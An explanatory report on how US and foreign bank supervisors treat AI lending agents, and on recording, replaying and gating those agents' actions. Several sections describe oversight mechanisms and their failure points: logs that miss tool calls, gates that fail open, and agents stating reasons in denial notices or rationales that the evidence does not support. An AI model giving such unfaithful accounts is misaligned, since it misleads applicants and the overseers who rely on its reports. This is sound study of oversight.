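The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), published on 4 November 2026, gives examiners a more specific framework for reviewing how banks use AI in ordinary business, including credit decisions. The title follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what the government used to call artificial intelligence, so the bulletin covers ordinary chatbots and lending agents as well as more powerful systems. The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

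The OCC's framework sets no new expectations for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to assess their own AI against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework lists things an examiner may consider, in sixteen components grouped under six pillars. The human controls and cybersecurity components each appear under two pillars.

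| Pillar | Subject | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions an agent may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification |
| Control | Preventing unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
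| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible harm grows, however advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Examiners may also consider how much authority the bank has given the agent and how closely people oversee it. This approach is sensible, but it could understate the risk of an agent that only summarises loan files. Such an agent has no formal authority, but it can effectively decide a case if the underwriter reads only the summary.

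The OCC's supervisory framework has no separate component for explainability, but includes it among the factors for classifying risk, alongside others such as customer impact and how easily the bank can reverse a decision, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). In the compliance component, the OCC recognises that an opaque system may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach, and that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. The OCC gave explainability more prominence in May 2022, when its official Kevin Greenfield told Congress that it was one of four key risks of AI, according to Mondaq's *Supervisory expectations for artificial intelligence outlined by US OCC*. He was referring to how well a bank's staff understand and can explain outcomes, not to whether an agent's own explanation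 is faithful.

The component on model risk management suggests that some of the usual principles may be useful for agents, but that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. The reasons for adapting it include non-determinism (the same input can produce different outputs) and reliance on models that a third party continuously updates. An examiner could therefore reasonably ask why a bank had validated its lending agent once, on single runs, and did not repeat the validation after several updates, although neither the examiner nor the bank could cite a rule on the matter.

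How much testing an agent needs, and how independent that testing should be, may depend on how material its use is. Morrison Foerster report that a bank may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The distinction matters for denial notices. If an agent refuses 20,000 people a year and gives one in 200 a false reason, its reasons are 99.5% accurate, but the bank still sends 100 inaccurate notices.

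The framework suggests that before deploying an agent, a bank write down what the agent is and is not for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may do this again after a material change. An auditor can later check the agent's actions against this document. Data governance may also cover prompts, outputs and logs, including how long the bank keeps them. The OCC places documentation and auditability under assurance, the pillar concerned with evidence that controls keep working.

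### Room for deployment, or a gap?

The American Bankers Association, a trade group, welcomed the April guidance as making room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The article criticizes the guidance but partly agrees, because SR 11-7 suited statistical models that behave the same way each time, and applying it rigidly to language models had created uncertainty that slowed careful deployment. A validator who demanded a mathematical specification of a lending agent would have had to reject it or approve paperwork that explained nothing. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, adds that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical because the technology is moving so fast, but that banks must still face the risks.

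Supporters can also argue that supervisors don't need a new rulebook. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes this view in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), where he argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely.

The critics mainly complain that the agencies removed a standard without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. American Banker points out that agents often work in chains, with one agent's output feeding the next, so a mistake can spread before anyone notices. A bank may have an AI committee and a list of approved tools but be unable to name the person accountable for each agent. The article cites a Deloitte report that found nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous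 agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. Those figures cover companies generally, and banks may be better prepared because they have managed model risk for years.

State attorneys general share the concern and have asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026), *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee also wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise a bank, Law360 reported in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Those policies make the exclusion more significant, because an examiner who finds a badly tested agent can't cite SR 26-2 against the bank and has to show a breach of law or an unsafe practice instead.

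By June 2026, regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received from their umbrella group in September. In October, six people familiar with the matter told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

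The critics are right that banks have no agreed standard for a good answer to these questions. But the gap is narrower in lending than elsewhere, because Regulation B requires accurate reasons for denials regardless of what the model guidance covers. An examiner who finds false reasons in denial notices can cite a breach of law. There may be no equally specific rule for an agent that reconciles data or closes compliance alerts. Bringing agents back under SR 11-7 would also do little for the accuracy of denial reasons, because its tests concern a model's overall performance.

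### How other supervisors treat agents

Canada and the United Kingdom define models broadly enough to include a lending agent. Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, counts AI methods as models if they process input data to generate results, and the results need not be numbers. The UK's SS1/23, a supervisory statement in effect since May 2024, covers qualitative as well as quantitative outputs. An agent that returns only "decline" and a reason could therefore be a model in Canada or the UK but fall outside the US guidance. However, SS1/23 applies only to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

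In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, which explicitly include generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and judge each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. They would have 12 months to adapt after the authority issues the final version.

Supervisors generally treat weak explainability as a reason for tighter control rather than a ban. Under SS1/23, a bank may count poor explainability towards a model's complexity rating, which can lead to closer scrutiny. The Financial Stability Institute, a body at the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors, examined the question in *Managing explanations* (2025). The paper argues that existing rules on model risk often imply a need for explainability without stating it, and that banks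 may find it hard to meet these rules with complex AI models. Common techniques for explaining such models can be inaccurate or unstable. The paper suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the added risk.

That trade-off may be reasonable for a model that detects card fraud, but better predictions would not excuse an inaccurate denial notice.

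The EU's AI Act is more specific about records. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes, and allow monitoring of the system in use. The system's developer must build in this capability, and that may be the bank itself if it builds a credit agent on a bought model and puts it into service under its own name.

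Under the EU AI Act, a bank that uses a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, as part of the records that financial services law already requires. These duties have been postponed to December 2027, along with the Act's other high-risk rules. US consumer credit records must be kept for 25 months, so a bank that lends in both markets would do better to keep its logs for 25 months. The Act's logging article covers events, such as a credit check or a refusal, and does not require a log of the model's private reasoning.

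### Doubts about human review

Banks often respond to these uncertainties by having an employee approve the agent's decisions. The OCC's framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to step in. Morrison Foerster notes that the right level of human involvement may depend on the volume of work, among other factors.

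A high volume of decisions can quickly make the first arrangement resemble the second. An underwriter who must approve 150 refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has three minutes for each, which is enough to compare the stated reason with one or two figures but not to reassess the application.

European rules reflect doubts about this kind of review. Article 14 of the AI Act requires measures that help the people overseeing high-risk systems stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, the EU's data protection authorities said human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who sees only the agent's one-line summary would not meet that standard.

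In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC also warned that business staff who use a model are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. An underwriter whose manager counts completed files has a similar reason to accept an agent's neatly explained loan refusal without questioning it.

The override rate alone can't show whether reviewers are doing their job. If they reverse 0.8% of an agent's refusals, the agent may be very accurate or the reviewers may be missing most of its mistakes. A bank can find out by adding test files with known errors, such as a misread income. Suppose reviewers catch 20 out of 50, or 40%. If real mistakes are about as easy to spot and every override corrects one, then about 2% of the agent's refusals are wrong (0.8% ÷ 0.4), and reviewers are missing the mistakes in 1.2% of refusals.

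This works only for mistakes that reviewers can see in the file. It can't measure how often they miss a plausible but false reason, and giving them more time would not help, because nothing in the file contradicts such a reason.

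## Recording an agent's actions and replaying its decisions

An underwriter who reviews a refusal usually sees the applicant's file and the agent's answer. The bank can also keep an execution record, which stores the inputs, tool calls, arguments, results and outputs of one run, so an auditor can check what the agent did without relying on the agent's own account. The bank can then replay the case, which means running it again under stated conditions and comparing the result with the record.

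Unlike a scorecard, an agent may reach a different decision when it runs on the same file again. Replaying its decisions therefore gives a rate of agreement between runs, and an auditor needs to know what that rate measures.

### What an execution record must hold

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) sets out a protocol for recording and replaying the work of financial agents. In the case of the invented applicant, whose debts were 44% of her income when the limit was 43%, most of the protocol's fields would each let an auditor settle a question that could not be settled otherwise.

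| What the record holds | What an auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether a different answer on replay comes from a different model |
| Settings actually sent to the provider | How much randomness the original run allowed |
| Full prompt, including the tool definitions | Whether the agent's instructions mentioned the 43% limit |
| Tool names, in order | Whether the agent searched the policy before or after it settled on a refusal |
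| Arguments of each call | Whether it searched for the rules on personal loans or on mortgages |
| Results of each call | Whether the income check returned $5,000 or $500 |
| Errors and retries | Whether the income figure came from the first attempt or from a fallback after two time-outs |
| The model's raw output and the software's reading of it | Whether "decline" came from the model at all |

The settings need particular care, because a log may show what the firm's software was configured to send rather than what it sent. The temperature setting, for example, controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Khatchadourian's logs showed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests had left the setting out, so those models ran on the provider's default. The fault can also be in a component the bank did not write. Agno, a software library for building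 agents, used to silently drop a temperature of zero when it called Anthropic's Claude models, which then ran at a default near 1.0, according to Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026). A bank that logged its own configuration would still have recorded zero.

The last row of the table concerns the parser, the software that turns the model's text into a decision the bank's systems can use. When the parser in Khatchadourian's experiments found no valid decision, it filled in the last label on the task's list, and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from the model's own choices. A lender whose parser defaulted to "decline" would refuse applicants the agent had not decided on, and it would have no true reason to give in their notices.

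The experiments also lost evidence from the cases an auditor would most want to examine, those in which the decision changed between runs. When the software rewrote the logs of these cases, it left the tool outputs empty. A record should therefore be complete when the software first writes it, and nothing should overwrite it. Storing only a hash of the data (a short code computed from the data, which changes if they change) is not enough. A hash can show that a credit file differs from the one the agent read, but not which figure differs.

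An auditor also has to trust that nobody altered the record. Nian and colleagues grade this protection in four levels:

- no protection, so anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed;
- append-only storage, in which nobody can delete or reorder entries;
- hash chains, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it;
- digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that made it.

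In tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to answer.

Records outside the firm's control are even better. For instance, an auditor could use a credit bureau's inquiry log to confirm that the lender pulled the applicant's file on the day it claims. Ren and colleagues include such external records among ten kinds of evidence that a firm should keep about a trading agent. The studies they reviewed most often recorded the agent's own reasoning and confidence, and least often recorded whether the agent repeated its decision on identical inputs.

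### Live reruns and controlled replays

In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again and gets current data. Suppose the bank reruns the invented applicant's case three months after refusing her. Her credit history is now 17 months long, and she may have paid down her cards. If the agent approves her this time, the bank can't tell whether the agent is inconsistent or the new data changed its decision.

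A controlled replay rules out the second explanation by giving the agent the stored responses from the original run. The income check returns $5,000 again, and the credit file is the one from the day of the refusal. Playing back the responses in order is not enough, because the agent may request something it did not request before, such as bank statements, for which there is no stored response. The bank must decide in advance how to handle such requests. It might return an error, take the answer from a dated copy of its database, or stop the run and count it as a departure from the original path. It must also undo any changes made by earlier replays, such as a note added to the applicant's file, so that the agent works on the same case each time.

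Even a careful reconstruction of an agent's run can differ from the original without anyone noticing. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, with a fixed script in place of a model. The test saved 24 states partway through tasks and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the system's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. When that position was also saved and restored, every copy matched the original.

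The final outcomes were identical in every case, so comparing only the outcomes would have missed the fault. A bank should therefore compare replays with the execution record of the original run as well as with each other. If the income check timed out originally, it has to time out in the replay too.

### Why a hosted model does not repeat exactly

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it gives each possible token a score, and software picks one. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures it picks at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely, and a number called a seed can fix the sequence of random draws. A temperature of zero or a fixed seed would make the model produce the same output every time if its scores were always the same for the same input, but the scores vary slightly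 on a provider's servers.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, explains why a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A provider's server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The same loan application can therefore get slightly different scores when the server is busy and when it is quiet. When Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, it got 80 different texts. With software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

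Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 changes came from the 4.3% of steps in which the two best scores were closest. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing.

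A 0.19% chance of a changed token at each step adds up, because a model takes hundreds of steps to write an answer, and any changed token becomes part of the input to every later step. If the risk at each step were independent, a text of 500 tokens would have a 61% chance of at least one change (1 − 0.9981⁵⁰⁰). In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test on mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between the two conditions, before they trained the model to make such changes rarer. Many of these differences would only be in wording. But a near-tie between "approve" and "decline" seems most likely for a borderline applicant, who also has good grounds to dispute a refusal.

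Caching is another source of variation, particularly for agents. An agent sends its whole growing transcript to the model at each step, so servers save time by reusing calculations for the part they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated the effect by running 80 tool-using tasks one at a time, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. With reuse switched off, repeat runs matched token for token in all ten configurations. With reuse switched on, one small model took a different course from the recalculated version in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when it was compressed to four-bit numbers, a common way to save memory. The cache's contents depend on earlier requests, so a bank could keep an exact copy of its own request and still lack something that affected the answer.

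A fixed seed does not solve this because it controls only the random draws (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). In its *Advanced usage* guide, OpenAI tells developers to use the same seed and to watch the system fingerprint, a code that shows when the company has changed its configuration. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also caution that exact replay may be unavailable for hosted models, as it was on the one hosted set-up they tried.

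Some providers have removed the controls. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a customer sets, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. The hosted models in *AgentFairBench* offered neither a temperature nor a seed, and the records did not show the provider's temperature. *AgentFairBench* estimated it at about 0.85 for the main model and 0.47 for the smallest, by measuring how often a local model repeated its answers at known temperatures. These estimates are rough, since models may respond differently to the same temperature, but they suggest that the hosted models were sampling randomly.

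Exact repetition is possible, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that software whose output doesn't depend on batch size runs at roughly half the speed. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may explain why engineers mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification rather than in live services. A bank can choose to accept the slowdown if it runs an open model on its own machines, but with a hosted model it usually has to treat each answer as one draw from a range of possible answers and measure how wide that range is.

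### Measuring agreement between runs

Suppose a bank replays one case *N* times. Let *n*(*d*) be the number of runs that return decision *d*, and *m*(*t*) the number that follow path *t*, meaning a particular sequence of tool calls. Then:

- decision agreement = the largest *n*(*d*) ÷ *N*;
- path agreement = the largest *m*(*t*) ÷ *N*;
- case unanimity = the number of cases in which every run agreed ÷ the number of cases.

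If nine of ten replays decline the invented applicant, decision agreement is 0.9. If six of the ten follow the same sequence of tool calls, path agreement is 0.6. Those six may include the replay that did not decline her, because the most common decision and the most common sequence are identified separately. Case unanimity applies to a whole set of cases, and hers would count as a case on which the replays disagreed.

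Path agreement also depends on what counts as the same path. A firm can compare just the tools' names, the names and arguments, or the names, arguments and results. Each added detail can lower agreement but never raise it, so a path agreement figure means little unless the firm says which details it compared.

Unanimity becomes less likely as the number of runs rises, even if the agent stays the same. If an agent declines a given applicant 90% of the time and approves her 10% of the time, and each run is independent, the probability that all N runs agree is 0.9ᴺ + 0.1ᴺ. This is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. A vendor that tested three runs per case would therefore appear to have a much steadier agent than one that tested eight. The average decision agreement would barely change, at about 91% for three runs and 90% for eight.

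An agent can look more or less consistent depending on the measure used. In Khatchadourian's data, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data-quality cases three times each and reached the same decision all three times in 84% of them. Its decision agreement was higher, at 94.7%, because a case that splits two to one still scores two thirds on that measure.

Matching replays also don't prove that the agent would always make the same decision. If each new run has probability *p* of departing from the original decision, then *n* independent runs all match it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives its upper limit at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n*. After 20 matching replays, the chance of a different decision could still be about 15% (the exact limit is 14%). Lowering the limit below 1% takes about 300 matching replays.

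The formula assumes independent runs. Twenty replays sent within one quiet minute may share the same batch size and cache, so they may agree more often than twenty replays spread over a week. The formula also applies to one case at a time. Three hundred matching runs on 300 different applications put a limit of about 1% on the average rate of change, but the rate could still be much higher for a few borderline applicants.

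### How often financial agents repeat their decisions and steps

Khatchadourian's first study analysed 2,957 recorded runs on two invented tasks, each with 50 cases. In one, the agent investigated an alert about a transaction and chose whether to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate further. In the other, it dealt with an error in financial data by fixing it, escalating it or quarantining the record. The study tested seven models, running those on local machines eight times per case and hosted ones three times.

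The agents repeated their decisions more often than the steps behind them, sometimes by a wide margin. On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision every time in 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, involving a negative trade price, it quarantined the record in all three runs but called the tool that escalates a problem to a person only in the first, a difference that would not appear in a record of the decisions alone.

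By contrast, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, used the same sequence of tools in every run for 92% of the compliance cases but reached the same decision in every run for only 86%. Granite 3.3 scored 100% on every measure in the compliance task because it called no tools, so its paths were all empty and therefore identical.

The study's models are old by the standards of late 2026, and faults in its logs limit what it can show. Some repeated decisions may be the parser's defaults, and the logs did not consistently preserve arguments or results. The study is most useful for showing that decisions and paths need separate measurements.

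*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, July 2026, revised several times since) repeated the two tasks with newer models and better records. On 23 July, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through all 100 cases three times. Ten of the 600 runs lacked a valid record. A rule fixed in advance excluded every case with such a run, which left 570 runs.

| Model | Same decision | Same tools, in order | Same tools, arguments and results |
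|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

The first column shows decision agreement, and the others show path agreement. Terra's average decision agreement of 95.1% over three runs could still mean that it changed its decision at least once in up to 15% of cases, because a case that splits two to one lowers the average by only a third of a case. Even when a model made the same decision all three times, its full path varied in about two thirds of cases.

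Some differences in the last column are trivial, because the comparison counts a new path even when an agent only rephrases its note to a colleague. Case DQ-003, which concerned a missing identifier for a security, shows both a trivial difference and a more serious one. In every run, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same tools in the same order to look up the details of the problem, the reference data and the history of earlier fixes, then escalated to a person. But in the first of the three runs, it searched the history with a slightly different phrase and found nothing. In the other two, it found an entry showing that staff had escalated 50 similar cases. The agent also worded its reason for escalating differently each time, so full path agreement was one in three.

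The difference in wording is probably harmless, but the difference in the search means that only two of the three runs had a precedent to rely on. If all three had cited past practice as their reason, the third run's explanation would have had no basis.

Varied tool arguments mattered less in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), which ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. The models succeeded 90% of the time on tasks with consistent tool sequences and 61% of the time on those with less consistent ones, but the consistency of the arguments did not predict success. The models were older and ran at a temperature of 1.0, and many of the differences in arguments were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice". In lending,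 a changed argument might mean a different section of the policy guide, so an auditor has to read the differences as well as count them.

Agents can behave far more consistently when the task leaves them less choice. Khatchadourian also tested two small local models on a task that required the same four lookups in every case. In every case with complete records, the decision, the final text and the full path were identical across eight runs. The models and the task both differed from those in the main test, so the fixed workflow may not be the only cause. Still, a lender that wants repeatable records has good reason to require the same checks for every application instead of letting the agent choose them.

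Neither study can show how often agents vary in a working bank. Khatchadourian wrote the cases, the tools returned invented data, and no independent expert judged which decisions were right or which changes in an agent's path would matter. In the July test, one combination of model and task had only 44 usable cases, one below the planned minimum, so the results are descriptive.

Averages can hide individual failures too. With an older model, Qwen 2.5 7B, decision agreement and path agreement were both 99.625% over 100 cases because opposite discrepancies in two cases cancelled out. In one of those cases, all eight runs returned the decision to fix an error automatically, but the record of one run stopped before the call that applied the fix. In a bank, the equivalent would be a loan marked as approved with no instruction to pay it out.

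### Incomplete and disorganised records

High agreement between records is no evidence that they are complete. In September 2026, Khatchadourian tested this by removing tool calls from records. Two small models each handled eight simple reconciliation cases three times, for a total of 48 runs, and the decisions and full paths agreed perfectly in every case. Khatchadourian then made two altered copies of each record, one without its first tool call and one without any tool calls.

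The three records of each case still agreed perfectly in both altered sets, because all three had lost the same calls. A check of the records' format also passed every record. A search for the tools each case required caught the deletions in 24 of the 48 records in each set, but missed the rest because those cases required no tools. The only check that caught every deletion compared each record with a second one, which the software that ran the tools had made as each call finished.

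A fault like this could easily arise in a bank. If a software update stopped logging policy searches, every replay would lack them, but the agreement figures would look as good as before. A separate record from the tool's side would reveal the gap. In the experiment, both records came from the same computer process, so an error that affected both would have gone undetected. A bank could get a more independent record from the logs of the credit bureau or of its own policy database.

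A complete record may still be hard to use. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) built QuantHarness, a system in which agents turn a request for a trading strategy into tested code. They had a language model audit three versions of 44 run records, with the same limit on lookups for each. The first version had files organised by stage and linked together, the second had the same files without the organisation, and the third had only the final products.

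The auditor located the exact evidence it was asked for every time in the organised records, 43.2% of the time in the unorganised ones and 27.6% of the time in the final products. Replay succeeded for all 44 organised records and for none of the others. In a replay, the system reran the validation and the backtest, then used the saved verdict of a reviewing model to reconstruct whether it should have accepted the strategy. It did not ask an agent to decide again, so the test measured how usable the records were but not how stable the agents were.

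The score of zero for records that held the same files partly reflects a strict test. A replay counted only if every part of it succeeded, and the auditor had a limited number of lookups. A human with unlimited time might have managed some of the replays. But an examiner with hundreds of loan files to sample doesn't have that time, so a lender would do well to link every prompt, tool result and approval to one application number and one step in the process.

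### What replay would show about the invented applicant

Suppose the bank has a complete record of the agent's refusal of the invented applicant. From the record alone, the bank can show that the agent checked her income, read her credit file, found the 43% limit and returned "decline". If the bank then replays her case 20 times with the stored tool responses and the agent declines her every time, it can also say with 95% confidence that the chance of a different decision under those conditions is below about 15%. The conditions include the model version, so the bank can't run more replays once the provider has retired that model.

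The bank would learn more from a mixed result. If the agent declined her in 14 replays and approved her in six, her refusal was partly due to chance. The six approvals would also count against the stated reason, because an agent that consistently applied a 43% limit would never approve a ratio of 44%.

Suppose that in six of the 20 refusals the agent never searched the policy but still wrote that her ratio exceeded the limit of 43%. Path agreement is then at most 70%, and only if the other 14 runs all followed the original path. This gap gives the auditor reason to check evidence support, which is how far the information the agent had in a run supports the claims in its output. Khatchadourian defines it as the number of supported claims divided by the number of checkable claims. The agent's explanation contains two checkable claims, that her ratio is 44% and that the limit is 43%. The record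 supports both in the 14 runs with a policy search, so those runs score 1. The other six score 0.5 because the record supports only the first claim, unless the limit also appeared in the agent's instructions. If it appeared in neither place, the model may have guessed the limit or learned it in training, and would be right only by luck.

Recording and replaying a decision doesn't establish that it was correct. If the income check missed a second job, the stored response would contain the same mistake, and all 20 replays would repeat it. In *DFAH-Bench*, one small model chose "investigate" all three times for a discrepancy of 2,000 cents, although the rule required it to escalate anything from 1,000 cents. Its decision agreement and path agreement were both perfect.

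The 20 refusals also don't establish why the agent declined her. Each replay used the same debts, 14 months of credit history and 82% card use. Because all three were present every time, the refusals are as consistent with her card use being the reason as with her debts, and running more replays of the same file would not settle which it was.

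## Reasons an agent states before it acts

Replaying the invented applicant's case can't show whether the agent declined her because of her debts, her short credit history or her card use. The bank could ask the agent, and it learns more if it asks before the refusal takes effect. A pre-action rationale is a statement of reasons that the agent must give and the firm must store before the firm's software will carry out an action. The agent writes the rationale as part of its output, so the firm receives it even when the provider withholds the chain of thought.

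### From proposal to action

The firm needs a gate, which is software that sits between the agent and its tools and can stop a tool call. For a refusal, the process might run like this:

1. The agent finishes its checks and proposes an action, such as calling the function that records a refusal and sends the notice.
2. It fills in a fixed form with its reasons and the evidence for each, citing the tool call that returned the evidence.
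3. The firm's software adds the time and stores the form where the agent can't change it.
4. The gate compares the form with the lender's policy, the proposed action and the execution record.
5. The gate allows the action, blocks it or sends it to an employee, and stores the result.
6. If the gate allows the action, the software runs it.

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system in which each stored entry holds the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that matches the request with its record. An auditor can then see both what the agent wrote and which rules the gate applied.

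The gate must not accept the agent's statements as proof that they are true. *NOMOS* (2026) takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If a lending agent wrote that the applicant had agreed to a smaller loan, such a gate would ignore the claim unless she had said so herself.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, built a gate that uses a form of this kind. The agent must declare the action's purpose, the tool, the policy rules it relies on, the expected effect, the risk level, its uncertainty and any untrusted material it read. The gate checks these claims against facts held on the firm's server. A contradiction blocks the action, and missing evidence or high uncertainty sends the action to a person. The strictest result from the gate and the firm's other controls always applies, so a convincing rationale can't authorise anything those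 controls forbid. If an employee later approves a case, the gate must load the current facts and check again.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 136 cases, of which 96 contained a serious contradiction. A gate that required only a free-text justification let 60 of the 96 through. The other 36 were high-risk actions that went to review anyway, so the justification stopped nothing. A gate that required a properly completed form but did not check its contents let 55 through, and the full check let none through. Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the cases, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the software follows its rules. Still, the comparison suggests that a mandatory "reason" box would do little to stop contradictory actions if a bank checked only that the agent had filled it in.

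Agents can also fill in the form badly. When four hosted models wrote the claims themselves, the gate reached the intended decision in 71 of 96 first attempts, and in 66 of 96 after the models received feedback and could correct their answers. A firm therefore has to decide what happens after a failed check. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), the agent learns why the call failed the check and may submit it again. If the call fails a second time, the gate directs the agent to reply to the user instead.

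The gate can also fail. If the code for the gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) crashes, the agent's call proceeds, to avoid blocking valid work. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) sends an action to review if no rule covers it or required evidence is missing. Sending such actions to review suits lending better, but it needs staff to clear the queue, because a US lender has only 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision.

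A gate controls only the actions that pass through it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves mathematically that its gate allows only calls that satisfy the written policy. This protection holds if every consequential call goes through the gate and the gate's information is accurate. It covers the execution of actions, "not the model's reasoning". Refusals made in conversation are easy to miss. A chat agent that tells a customer she would not qualify may already have refused her credit without calling any function that a gate could block.

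### Which lines an auditor can verify

A good rationale for declining the invented applicant might contain the following lines.

| Line in the rationale | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Proposed action: decline the loan, with no counteroffer | Compare it with the request the software received |
| Monthly income: $5,000 (income check) | Compare it with the stored result |
| Monthly debts: $2,200 (credit file) | Compare it with the stored file |
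| Debt-to-income ratio: 44% | Recalculate it |
| Maximum ratio: 43% (policy search) | Read the stored passage and confirm that it was in force that day |
| Also read: 14 months of credit history, 82% card use (credit file) | Compare both figures with the stored file |
| Principal reason: the ratio exceeds the maximum | Confirm that the policy allows this reason, but not that it drove the decision |
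| Credit history and card use did not affect the decision | Nothing, from the record alone |
| The decision would be "approve" with monthly debts of $2,150 or less | Nothing, until the bank tests it |

The rationale contains six checkable claims, which cover her income, debts, ratio, credit history, card use and the policy's 43% limit. The record supports all six, so evidence support is 6 ÷ 6, or 1. If the agent had misread her 14 months of credit history as 4, the score would fall to 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, and the gate could return the form before the bank refused her.

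An average score is a poor test of whether to let an action run, though, because an agent can raise it by adding true but irrelevant facts. An agent that makes 19 correct claims and gets an income figure wrong would still score 0.95 for evidence support. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) proves that an established test of faithfulness has a similar weakness. A model can get a perfect score by repeating its whole input as the explanation, which gives no information about what influenced it. A lender should therefore require support for every fact behind a principal reason, however well the rest of the form scores.

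An adverse action notice depends on the last three lines, which still rest largely on the agent's word. Ren and colleagues put an agent's own reasoning at the bottom of their five levels of audit evidence, in a class they call "management representation". Internal records, such as tool-call logs, rank one level higher. A reader who has confirmed six figures in a rationale may then put too much trust in its sentence about the principal reason.

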